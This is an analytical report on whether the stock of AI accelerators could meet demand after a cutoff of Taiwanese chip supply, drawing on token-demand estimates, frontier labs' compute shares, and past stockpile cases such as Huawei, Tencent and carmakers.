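The calibrated model gives 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts and 0.5 billion with 128,000-token prompts. Epoch AI compares these figures with a possible demand of 0.2 to 4 billion output tokens a second.

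That range describes what software engineers might want, and actual use may be very different. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 1 million output tokens each per day if agents read 25 tokens for every one they write. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If that share of the world's engineers used AI at Meta's rate, they would need about 0.2 billion output tokens a second. If they each spent $300 a day on Kimi, they would need 4 billion.

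Epoch AI estimates that demand grows about tenfold a year, because Google's token volume and the total across all providers have both grown at about that rate. At that rate, demand doubles every 3.6 months. The table shows how long demand would take to use all the capacity of the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 if nobody added chips or improved efficiency.

| Prompt length, tokens | Capacity, billion output tokens a second | Months until full, starting from 0.2 billion | Months until full, starting from 4 billion |
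|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 | 24 | 8 |
| 25,000 | 6 | 18 | 2 |
| 128,000 | 0.5 | 5 | Already short |

The comparison's results range from no time at all to two years, which is too wide to give a useful estimate of months of service. It does show that the type of use matters as much as the number of users, since moving from short prompts to very long ones reduces capacity 40-fold.

Epoch AI expects capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and prompt length, much more slowly than tokens, and concludes that a shortage is probably near. But the tenfold figure for token growth counts tokens that providers served, so they must have made up the difference somehow. The growth rates alone therefore don't show how much demand went unmet.

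### Why token counts are a weak measure of need

Google reported serving 1.2 billion tokens a second, very likely counting both input and output. If there were eight input tokens for each output token, output was about 130 million tokens a second. Exponential View, a newsletter, estimated that all providers together served about 5 billion tokens a second, input and output combined.

A simple check suggests that such totals can be very misleading. If the Blackwells in Epoch AI's model can generate 20 billion tokens a second in answer to 8,000-token prompts, they are also processing 160 billion prompt tokens a second, for a total of 180 billion. With 128,000-token prompts, the total is about 65 billion. The world's 5 billion tokens a second would then occupy only 3% to 8% of the Blackwells and none of the other chips. Yet chips seemed to be scarce, since rental prices were rising and Anthropic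 was limiting its customers' use.

Much of the missing demand probably comes from larger models. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Part of the difference is profit, but Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5.5 is also significantly larger. Training, experiments and AI systems that don't process language also use many chips without adding to the published token counts. Operators also need spare capacity for busy hours.

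Caching, by contrast, reduces the compute that agents need. An agent sends much of the same text again at every step, and if the cache still holds the results, the chips can skip most of the prefill. In *AgentX*, a coding benchmark built for SemiAnalysis, more than 95% of the input came from the cache (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026). Epoch AI treats each request as a single exchange, so its figure of 0.5 billion output tokens for very long prompts is probably too low for coding agents. The chips still have to hold the cache in memory and read it during decoding, which limits the gain.

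Tokens also vary widely in how much anyone needs them. An automatic summary above search results counts the same as a line of code that a company would pay for. Revenue gives more weight to valuable work. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) found that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than quadrupled in 2025, then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. This growth is extremely fast, but the 2025 figure is well below tenfold. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of demand because it can rise when prices rise.

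### What new chips add and what software adds

In a cutoff, growth from new chips would stop once crews had installed the last available ones, but growth from software could continue. The 3.4-fold figure covers only hardware growth, because Epoch AI's model includes more and better chips but not improvements in AI models and serving software.

The same is probably true of the 4.6-fold growth that Li found in the capacity to run agents, because the index behind it compares hardware (described in Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The extra computing power accounts for a factor of 2.6. The remaining factor of 1.8 would then come from newer chips having better memory and links per H100e. A cutoff would stop both the growth in computing power and the improvement in memory and links.

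Nobody seems to have measured the contribution of software directly, but dividing the growth in tokens served by the growth in hardware capacity gives the growth that hardware does not explain. If the number of tokens served grew tenfold in a year and hardware capacity grew 3.4-fold to 4.6-fold, the remaining factor is 2.2 to 2.9. Better software and smaller models probably account for much of it. Providers may also have served more cached tokens or moved chips from research to inference, but they could not repeat that kind of shift every year. If the average model grew larger, however, software must have improved by more than this factor.

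These figures suggest that after a cutoff the existing fleet would have to absorb the growth in computing needs that new hardware had been covering, somewhere between 3.4-fold and 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, the computing power users need would double every five to seven months. In the service formula, this growth is the difference between growth in demand and growth in efficiency. The estimate is rough because the token counts behind it are poor and because demand would not keep growing tenfold if prices rose.

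Individual tests show much larger gains from both hardware and software. SemiAnalysis measured GB200 racks at up to 55 times the performance of H100s, although each GB200 chip counts as only 2.5 H100e. Nvidia reports up to 30 times as much output per megawatt from Vera Rubin as from the GB300 on one agent benchmark. Converge Digest, a trade publication, cites gains of up to fivefold on GB200s from better serving software alone. These are all best cases, and a fleet running many models for many kinds of users would gain much less.

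Some software gains are also already in use. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times, but most large providers probably do it already, so it would add little to their output in a cutoff.

Models that are cheaper to run might let existing chips cover more demand. According to Epoch AI, the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Those declines reflect cheaper hardware and lower profit margins as well as better models. They also apply to a fixed level of performance, and most customers soon want a higher one. After a cutoff, customers would need far fewer chips if they were content with last year's quality, but might not need fewer at all if they always wanted the newest model.

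Efficiency can also increase demand, because work that used to be too expensive becomes worth doing. Finding efficiency improvements requires experiments that run on the same chips. A developer that moved its research chips to serving customers would ease the shortage immediately but might slow the efficiency gains that would ease it later.

### How much the frontier labs use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. The last column compares its central estimates with the 16 million H100e that were running, assuming installation takes one quarter.

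| Developer | Million H100e | 90% interval | Share of operating stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 1.3–2.2 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | 1.0–2.5 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 0.8–1.7 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 | 0.6–1.6 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 | 0.6–0.7 | 4% |
| Total | 6.1 | | 38% |

Epoch AI concluded in May that the five labs probably used less than half of the operating stock. The later estimates support this if chips take one quarter to install. If they take two, only 12 million H100e were running, and the five labs used about 51% of them. The table leaves out chips that cloud companies use to serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to cloud customers. These chips might add about 25% to each of those two labs' totals.

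The rest of the stock runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' language models, image and video generators and scientific models, among other things. After a cutoff, OpenAI and Anthropic could try to rent more of these chips. Anthropic already agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre (about 300,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, which is more than it spent on computing in all of 2025.

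Other owners may be less willing. In mid-2025, roughly half of Meta's AI computing power went to choosing which posts and advertisements to show users, which is how the company earns its money. Google allocates about half of its AI computing power to its cloud business, where it has contracts with customers.

The two developers' share is also growing. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. In November 2026, Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put growth in spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Computing power usually grows faster than spending because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. If both fleets quadrupled in 2026, together they would have about 12 million H100e by the end of the year, or 30% of the extrapolated operating stock of 39 million. At that pace, they would double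 again in six months, to 60% of that stock. Without new chips, nearly all of that increase would have to come from other users.

Each developer could also serve more users by moving its own chips from research to inference. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025. Research had a larger share in 2024, and *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's fleet that year served neither users nor training runs. Moving all the research chips to inference would double OpenAI's capacity to serve users, enough to cover five to seven months of growth in demand at the rates estimated above. OpenAI would have to stop developing new models for that whole period, so a partial shift seems much more likely.

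### The largest training runs

Researchers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations. As of 2026, the largest run Epoch AI had estimated was for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The number of operations in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold.

One million H100e could do much more than that in 90 days. An H100's peak rate is about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, and 90 days contain 7.8 million seconds. At peak speed the chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁸ operations. Training runs never reach the peak, and many use 16-bit arithmetic, which halves it. Assuming 20% of the 8-bit peak (or 40% of the 16-bit peak), the result is

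10⁶ × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.2 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁷ operations

This is about six times the size of Grok 4's training run. A developer that trained in 8-bit arithmetic at 35% of peak speed could do about 11 times as much computation as that run.

If the largest training run grows fivefold a year from Grok 4 in July 2025, it would reach about 5 × 10²⁷ operations in December 2026, or between 3.6 and 6.3 × 10²⁷ using Epoch AI's interval. Under the 20% assumption, a run of 5 × 10²⁷ operations would need 1.6 million H100e for 90 days, about 4% of the operating stock. The training formula uses this 4% as the starting share, which in theory leaves room for several more years of growth.

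A single developer would run short of chips much sooner. If OpenAI's fleet quadrupled in 2026, it would have about 7 million H100e at the end of the year, perhaps half of them for research and development. A training run using 1.6 million H100e would take up nearly half of the research and development share. Doubling the run once, which takes about five months at fivefold annual growth, would displace almost every other experiment. Further growth would require taking chips from users, renting chips or training for longer.

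The chips also have to work together. The Amazon campus in Indiana that Anthropic uses has about 700,000 H100e. Colossus 2, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* identified in November as the world's largest AI data centre, was due to expand to about 1.4 million H100e. A run using 1.6 million H100e would exceed the capacity of either site, so the developer would have to connect several sites or train for longer than 90 days.

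Actual training runs may not have kept to the trend. Leading developers disclose little about their training, and Epoch AI has only limited data on closed models since early 2025. A year or more without a larger known run could mean that developers are keeping larger runs secret, or that they have used their new chips for experiments and inference instead. In the second case, the largest run would start from a smaller share of the chip stock and could keep growing for longer.

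### How demand bent in 2026

The 2026 shortage gave some indication of how users and developers would adjust to a cutoff. GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of the year. If the elasticity of demand was 0.5, the invented figure used earlier, customers would have wanted about 14% more computing power at the old price than was available. If it was 0.2, they would have wanted about 5% more. Excess demand was therefore probably modest, at least in the rental market. Large developers buy most of their computing power under long contracts, so rental prices may not reflect how short of it they were.

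Besides tightening its limits at peak hours, Anthropic offered customers incentives to use its models at other times. Shifting use this way can save a lot of capacity with little downside, because an operator needs enough chips for its busiest hour and many of them are used less at night. If the peak were 1.5 times the average (an invented ratio), spreading the work evenly would let the same fleet do 50% more, enough to cover three to four months of growth at the rates estimated above. Some work, such as an agent's check of a large body of code, can often wait until night, but people chatting with a model usually want an answer immediately.

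Switching to models that need less computing power could save far more. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the hardware likely to be produced from 2025 to 2027 could run enough agents to supply the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees, using the most capable models. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that needs less computing power, the same hardware could supply the hours of about 8 billion. The chips could therefore do 11 to 57 times as much work, provided the model can do the job.

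Even an 11-fold saving would offset more than a year and a half of growth. No provider could achieve all of it, because some customers already use cheap models and others need the best ones. Epoch AI expects providers in a shortage to reserve their largest models for work such as coding, where customers will pay high prices, while everyday users move to smaller ones. Most people would then keep some access to AI long after a cutoff, though its quality would fall first.

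Some of the fastest-growing demand comes from AI developers. The value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That pace would mean roughly 4,000-fold growth in a year, so it cannot last long even with plenty of chips. OpenAI could cap this use without breaking any promise to a customer, but its research would then probably slow down.

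## Past cutoffs and how long stockpiles lasted

American labs rationed their users in 2026 while new accelerators were still arriving every week. Companies that have lost a major supplier had a harder time, and how their stockpiles ran down is a rough guide to how a stockpile of accelerators would. The best-known cases are Huawei's phones, the Nvidia reserves of Chinese cloud companies, Huawei's AI chips, and the car industry, which ran short of chips in 2021 and again in 2025.

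### Huawei's phones

Huawei designs its own phone processors, called Kirin, and until 2020 TSMC made the most advanced ones. The US government put Huawei on a trade blacklist in May 2019, which gave the company some warning before the cutoff. A year later, the newspaper Nikkei reported that Huawei had stockpiled up to two years' supply of the most important American chips for its servers and mobile base stations. Its stock of Kirins was much smaller. According to press reports, its final stock of the newest one, the Kirin 9000, was around 9 million. Huawei had shipped about 240 million phones in 2019. At that pace, 9 million processors would have lasted about two weeks, although Huawei also held older Kirins.

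On May 15, 2020, the US Commerce Department barred chipmakers from using American tools to make Huawei's designs without a licence. It gave them 120 days to finish orders already in production, and TSMC made its last shipment to Huawei in mid-September.

Huawei's stock of Kirin phone processors lasted about two years. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, put Huawei's share of the world's phone processors at zero in the third quarter of 2022. Huawei stretched the stock by selling far fewer phones. Its shipments in the last quarter of 2020 were already about 40% lower than a year earlier, and in all of 2021 it shipped only about 35 million phones. Some of the fall came from the sale of its budget brand, Honor, in November 2020. The stock's time to survive, meaning how long it could have met demand in full, was a few months at most.

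Huawei ran out of other parts before it ran out of processors. Its P50 phone, launched in July 2021, used the Kirin 9000, which has a 5G modem, but the phone worked only on 4G networks, reportedly because Huawei could no longer buy the radio parts for 5G. To stretch its stock, Huawei kept Kirins for expensive models and bought 4G processors from Qualcomm under an American licence. In August 2023, three years after TSMC's last shipment, Huawei launched a phone with a Chinese-made replacement, a 7 nm Kirin from SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker.

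Richard Yu, who ran Huawei's phone business, said in August 2020 that the Kirin 9000 would probably be the company's last high-end Kirin chip. In September Guo Ping, then the rotating chairman, said Huawei had enough chips for its business customers but was still looking for a solution for phones. In 2021 its revenue from consumer products fell by about half, while its revenue from network operators fell by only about 7%. Huawei could store years of chips for base stations but only weeks of chips for phones, because it sells far fewer base stations.

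### Chinese cloud companies

Chinese cloud companies lost access to Nvidia's chips in stages. In October 2022 the US government barred exports of the A100 and H100 to China, and Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links to other chips. New rules in October 2023 barred the H800 too. Nvidia then released the H20, which has far less computing power but plenty of memory. From April 2025, exporting the H20 to China also required a licence.

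Two companies told investors in November 2023 how long their chip stockpiles would last. Tencent was the first to order H800s, according to Deng in *Tencent can shoulder latest US tech export restrictions*. Its president, Martin Lau, said it had enough for "at least a couple more generations" of its AI model, Hunyuan. Li (2023), writing for the news site TMTPost, also quoted Lau's warning that the ban would limit Tencent's ability to rent out chips through its cloud service. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said its reserve could support improvements to its chatbot, Ernie Bot, for another one or two years, according to Fan (2023) in *US chip export rules to have limited impact on Baidu*. Robin Li added that inference needed less powerful chips.

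Baidu's two years ended in November 2025. It presented Ernie 5.0 that month, so development had continued. But it was no longer relying on its reserve alone, because earlier that year it had switched on a cluster of 30,000 Kunlun chips of its own design.

Tencent kept extending its forecast of how long its chips would last. In May 2025, 18 months after the first forecast, Lau said that the company had enough high-end chips to train "a few more generations" of models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s Tencent boasts of 'strong stockpile' of AI GPUs*. KrASIA's *Tencent says chip stockpile can power AI training for "generations"* reports that Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba had bought billions of dollars' worth of H20s before the April rule. Without new chips, the number of generations left would otherwise be expected to fall as Tencent used up its H800s. Lau had also come to believe that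 smaller clusters could train good models, so each generation would need fewer chips. In August 2025 he still said that Tencent had enough chips for training, and many options for inference, according to Li (2025).

Tencent's rental business ran short of chips first. By May 2025 the company had given it lower priority, keeping chips for uses that earned money immediately, such as advertising and content recommendation. In November Lau said that cloud revenue would have grown faster without the chip shortage, according to DealStreetAsia's *China's Tencent says chip shortage curbs cloud growth despite strong Q3 results*. Tencent's capital spending fell 24% in the third quarter, to 13 billion yuan. Management blamed the supply of AI chips, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains*.

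A year later Tencent said that the shortage would also affect training. Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) reports that Lau said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had less advanced computing power available, whether rented or built abroad, and that Tencent's next model might take longer to release. He was more confident about inference because he thought Chinese chips could fully support it. Tencent's prediction of a couple more generations roughly came true, but only because it kept finding other chips.

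Chinese-made chips were one source of supply. In May 2026, James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, expected their supply to grow month by month, though The Decoder's *Tencent plans to ramp up AI spending* found this hard to reconcile with a Bloomberg report. Tencent's capital spending recovered to 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, more than six times the depressed figure of a year earlier and nearly five times that of the same quarter in 2024. High equipment prices account for some of the increase.

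For training, Chinese chips were a poorer substitute. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend accelerators. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

American chips also kept reaching Chinese users, some of them legally. From January 2026 the US government considered licences for chips such as the H200 case by case, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Smugglers brought in others. Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia may also have acquired Blackwells without the required licences, according to Quartz (2026).

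Renting chips abroad avoided the need to import them. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) reports that ByteDance trained its Seed models in the United States on an American company's cloud. The paper notes that this kind of access can be cut off, unlike access to chips in a Chinese data centre.

In November 2026 the US government moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes a rule that requires a licence for any data centre, anywhere, that serves companies based in China with more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". One H100 counts as about 15,800 units (its peak 8-bit rate in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by eight), so the threshold equals only about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days from the rule's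 start to get a licence. They must also check for indirect Chinese ownership, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

The rule reduces the fraction of a chip stock that a given group of users can still reach (the "access share") without removing any chips from the world's stock. If a company rents its chips, a government can cut its access share within months, even if every machine keeps running.

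Tencent also got more work out of each chip. Lau told investors that its computing efficiency in training and inference was doubling every year. That is slower than the 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold yearly growth in tokens that remains after accounting for hardware, even though Tencent had more reason than most companies to use its chips efficiently.

### Huawei's AI chips

Huawei built its Ascend accelerators from foreign stockpiles of logic dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It obtained about 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC by buying through another company, Sophgo, in violation of US export controls. Chinese companies also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM, 11.4 million of them from Samsung. Samsung had HBM to sell to China because, according to Patel and colleagues, it had struggled to sell it to Western accelerator makers.

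American officials announced the HBM ban on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates. The US government had already been signalling the ban for nine months, according to ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*.

The stockpiles of TSMC logic dies and HBM stacks were fairly well matched. The Ascend 910B uses one logic die and four HBM stacks, and the 910C uses two dies and eight stacks. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* estimates that the TSMC dies were enough for 800,000 of the 910B and 1.05 million of the 910C. Those accelerators would need 11.6 million HBM stacks, slightly fewer than the number stockpiled.

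High-bandwidth memory (HBM) still ran short first, because SMIC could make more dies and Chinese memory makers could not yet supply much HBM. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. They calculate that Huawei could have made 1,175,000 in 2025 if it had had enough memory for every die.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had about 45 million gigabytes of the HBM left at the end of 2025. At 16 gigabytes each, 13 million stacks hold 208 million gigabytes, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of that, or about 166 million. Since late 2024 Huawei had made roughly 300,000 of its 910B chips, which hold 64 gigabytes each, and 610,000 of its 910C chips, which hold 128. If a fifth of the packages failed, making them used about 122 million gigabytes. At the same failure rate, the remaining 45 million would be enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs.

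Patel and colleagues estimate 2025 production of the 910C at 653,000 chips, and at that rate the remaining stock would last about five months. Memory smuggled in during 2025 probably saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips, which would extend the supply to eight months. A stockpile completed at the end of 2024 would therefore last until between late spring and late summer of 2026. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is speculative because it relies on unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue and an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte.

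In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of that year, which would force Huawei to rely on Chinese HBM and reduce its output. Epoch AI's median estimate of Huawei's 2026 output is five times the top of their forecast, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship the number Epoch estimates.

| Source of memory | Ascends in 2026, forecast by Patel and colleagues | Ascends in 2026, estimated by Epoch AI |
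|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM | 250,000–300,000 | 240,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM | None | 430,000 |
| Newly smuggled HBM | None assumed | 80,000 |
| Slower memory that is not HBM | None | 750,000 |
| Total | Up to 300,000 | 1.5 million |

The forecast for Chinese HBM was close, though each chip in Epoch AI's estimate needs less of it. Half of the total comes from a substitute that Patel and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei designed a new chip, the 950PR, to use slower memory. It has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C and is intended for prefill, where memory speed matters less.

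Huawei's recovery was weaker than the number of chips suggests. The 1.5 million Ascends provide about 880,000 H100e of computing power, less than 4% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. The old memory was also hard to use in new designs. The version of the 950 that does need HBM takes 24-gigabyte stacks, so Huawei could use its 16-gigabyte stacks only by continuing to make the 910C.

### Carmakers in 2021

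Many carmakers cancelled chip orders early in the pandemic, and when car sales recovered, other customers had taken the capacity. The carmakers' 2021 shortage was therefore not the complete loss of a supplier. In the US Department of Commerce survey, the median stock of chip buyers, including carmakers, fell from 40 days to less than five. Those figures cover only the 160 components that companies found hardest to buy, according to Electronic Design's *U.S. Warns Chip Shortage to Last Into Late 2022 as Inventories Dip*. They come from just 25 chip users, according to Knight's *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels*.

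The same survey found median demand as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019. If supply had stayed flat, buyers would have had to take 0.17 days' worth of chips out of stock each day. At that rate, 35 days' worth would have lasted nearly seven months. If deliveries had stopped completely, the same stock would have lasted about a month.

After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Toyota asked its suppliers to hold two to six months' worth of chips, and in February 2021 it said it had up to four months' worth. Its stock lasted longer than four months because chips kept arriving, and it kept its factories running for much of the year while competitors closed theirs. In August, after the pandemic closed parts plants in South-East Asia, Toyota cut its planned worldwide production for September by 40%.

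The chips that ran out were mostly cheap ones made with old processes. Carmakers made their supply last by building their most profitable models first and leaving out features such as heated seats. Ford parked thousands of nearly finished vehicles until the missing parts arrived. Forecasts were much too optimistic. AlixPartners, a consulting firm, raised its estimate of the car industry's lost revenue for 2021 from $61 billion in January to $110 billion in May and $210 billion in September.

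### The Nexperia dispute

The Nexperia dispute was closer to a sudden stop in supply. Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in the Netherlands, makes simple transistors and diodes, most of which cost a few cents. Carmakers use hundreds of them in each vehicle and held a few weeks' stock, according to the European carmakers' association, ACEA.

On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia's major decisions because it feared the company would move technology and production abroad. On October 4, China blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packaged around 70% of the chips the company made in Europe. European fabs could still make wafers, but Nexperia had too little capacity elsewhere to package them. TSMC's fab in Arizona would have the same problem if Taiwan's packaging plants closed.

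ACEA's estimate of a few weeks was about right for Honda, which stopped its plant in Celaya, Mexico, on October 28, 24 days after the ban. It also cut production in the United States and Canada. Most European carmakers kept running by buying parts from brokers and approving substitutes from other chipmakers, although some of their suppliers in Germany cut working hours. China announced exemptions on November 1 and exports restarted within about a week, so it is unknown how long the other carmakers could have lasted. Honda estimated that the shortage of these very cheap parts cost it 150 billion yen, or about $1 billion.

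### What carries over to a loss of Taiwan

Advance warning made a large difference in the Chinese cases. TSMC had four months to finish Huawei's last Kirin chips. More than half of the stockpiled HBM, 7 million stacks, arrived in China between the announcement of the ban and its enforcement. Without those stacks, and with the same 80% share of the rest, Huawei would have had about 77 million gigabytes. It used about 122 million by the end of 2025, so it would have run out during that year.

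The reference cutoff comes without notice. Even if a crisis built up over months, AI companies probably couldn't add much to their stocks. Huawei was able to buy HBM quickly because Samsung had some that other customers didn't want, but TSMC has nothing comparable to sell in late 2026. With a warning, buyers could at most get finished goods out of Taiwan sooner.

The Chinese stockpiles also lasted longer because other supplies kept arriving. Memory left over from the original stockpile accounts for only 280,000 of the 1.5 million Ascends in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. If supply from Taiwan stopped, buying, renting or smuggling chips from abroad would only move accelerators from one user to another. Chinese production would continue, at least for a while, but its 880,000 H100e a year would replace only about eight days of the world's planned deliveries at the late-2026 rate. Most of that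 production would probably stay in China.

Tencent's choice to keep scarce chips for its own products is more likely to be repeated. That could hurt OpenAI and Anthropic, because some of their cloud providers have their own AI models or advertising systems. While their long contracts last, the two developers are probably better protected than Tencent's smaller cloud customers were.

Company statements about reserves are weak evidence of how many months a stockpile would last. Tencent never said how many chips it had or how many it would need to train a generation of Hunyuan, and it was trying to reassure investors. If a cloud company said after a cutoff that it had enough chips for its next two models, it could make that true by training smaller models.

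A stockpile seems to last longer than expected when its users can accept something worse. Huawei could put slower memory in its accelerators and sell phones without 5G, and Tencent could train on smaller clusters. A carmaker can leave out heated seats, but it can't sell a car without a working engine controller. AI services are more like the Chinese cases, because a provider can move users to a smaller model or make them wait. Making new accelerators is more like making cars, since one missing part can hold up the finished product. A cutoff could therefore end accelerator deliveries sooner than a count of chips suggests, while AI services could continue at lower quality for longer than demand projections suggest.

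## Scenario studies of how long a gap would last

Whether a stock of accelerators is large enough depends on how long it has to last. Economists have published many estimates of what losing Taiwan's chips would cost, but they usually choose the length of the disruption for convenience. There are fewer estimates of how long it would take to replace Taiwan's chip factories, and they are less precise.

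### Economic studies

*Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's trade group, gives an early estimate of how long it would take to replace Taiwan's contract chipmakers. If they stopped production for a year, they would lose $42 billion in revenue, and makers of electronic devices would lose $490 billion. If they stopped permanently, building enough capacity elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion.

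The money would be less of an obstacle now. According to CNAS, five American technology companies planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for 2026 alone. The three years would be harder to shorten, even if the goal were to replace only the wafers needed for accelerators. Those are about a sixth of TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm wafers, whereas BCG and SIA counted all of Taiwan's contract chipmaking, including old processes. Replacing just those wafers would take far fewer fabs, but the first would take just as long to build.

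Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, based on work from 2022, estimates that a blockade would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk per year, without assuming how long the blockade would last. About $1.6 trillion of that is the revenue of companies that use Taiwanese chips, assuming each industry loses revenue in proportion to the share of its chips that TSMC makes. Rhodium mentions stockpiles only as something that could soften the effects of a short conflict.

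The newest detailed study, by Bloomberg Economics (2026), modelled chip shortages, lost trade and financial panic. For simplicity, it assumed that a war or a blockade would last one year. Its analysts thought that a war might plausibly last a few months, and that a blockade would end much sooner than a year because of its cost and the risk of escalation. In its model, world output would fall by 9.6% in the first year of a war between the United States and China, and by 5.3% in a blockade.

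Bloomberg Economics expects a blockade to use up chip inventories within weeks. Its model leaves inventories out, so factories that use chips cut output in line with the fall in chip supply. An earlier version from January 2024, Bloomberg Economics' *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, called inventories and replacement output a key uncertainty.

A confidential 2022 report was more optimistic about chip stockpiles. The consulting firm McKinsey wrote it for the Semiconductor Industry Association, with encouragement from the Biden administration. It found that many of the biggest American technology companies had enough chips to operate for several months before their businesses broke down, according to Mickle's February 2026 New York Times article, *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*.

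| Study | Method | Duration | Inventories |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG and SIA, 2021 | Share of devices that use Taiwanese chips | One year, or permanent | No separate allowance |
| Rhodium Group, 2022 | Revenue and trade at risk | None, annual rate only | Help only in a short conflict |
| McKinsey, 2022, reported by Mickle | Confidential | Not public | Several months at many large firms |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | Models of supply chains, trade and markets | One year | Gone within weeks |

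The estimates of "weeks" and "several months" may both be right, because a production line stops when its scarcest chip runs out, while a company can keep selling finished goods and running the machines it owns. For accelerators, the shorter estimate is closer to how long deliveries could continue, and the longer one to how long installed chips could keep running. McKinsey's figure predates the AI boom, so it is weak evidence about stocks in 2026. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) argues, more pessimistically, that companies can't easily stockpile chips or replace them with others.

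None of the published results treats AI computing separately, and applying them to accelerators without adjustment would be misleading. Bloomberg Economics estimates a 62% loss of cutting-edge logic chips, based on 2024 capacity. About 90% of advanced packaging would also be lost, so accelerator production would fall by around 90% under Bloomberg's rule that output follows the supply of the critical part.

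A war could also disrupt production outside Taiwan. The January 2024 version assumed that a war would severely curtail access to South Korean chips, and the 2026 version has South Korea's output falling by 23%. Such a war would threaten the HBM supply and Samsung's fabs. The reference cutoff is milder than a regional war in this respect.

The economic damage would also reduce demand for AI, but probably not by enough to matter much. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war would cut American output by 6.6%. If demand for AI computing fell by the same percentage and then grew as before, the existing fleet would last only two or three weeks longer, because demand has been growing so quickly. A stock market crash might have a larger effect by cutting off the investment that pays for research and training.

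### If Taiwan's factories came back

The reference cutoff is permanent, but a blockade might leave the fabs intact. Bloomberg Economics expects that fabs idled by a lack of supplies could take months to resume exports.

The gap in deliveries would therefore outlast the blockade. Suppose a blockade lasts three months, the fabs restart the day it ends, and every wafer in process has been ruined. A new wafer takes about six months to become a saleable accelerator, so the first new accelerators would be ready nine months after the blockade began. If restarting took another three months, the gap would be a year. If TSMC had preserved the unfinished chips, however, the packaging lines could produce accelerators within weeks of restarting.

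Past disruptions were mostly shorter than this. A 1999 earthquake shut Taiwan's Hsinchu Science Park for six days, according to BCG and SIA, and the 2011 earthquake in Japan closed several fabs for several months. These cases are a reasonable guide to a natural disaster but a poor guide to a war in which one side destroys the fabs.

### What would survive outside Taiwan

There seems to be no published figure for the share of accelerator supply that would survive, but the production estimates give a rough ceiling. Accelerators use about 65,000 advanced logic wafers a month. TSMC originally planned for its first Arizona fab to make 20,000 a month. If the fab reached that rate and made only accelerator dies, it could supply about 30% of the dies, enough for 1.1 million H100e a month.

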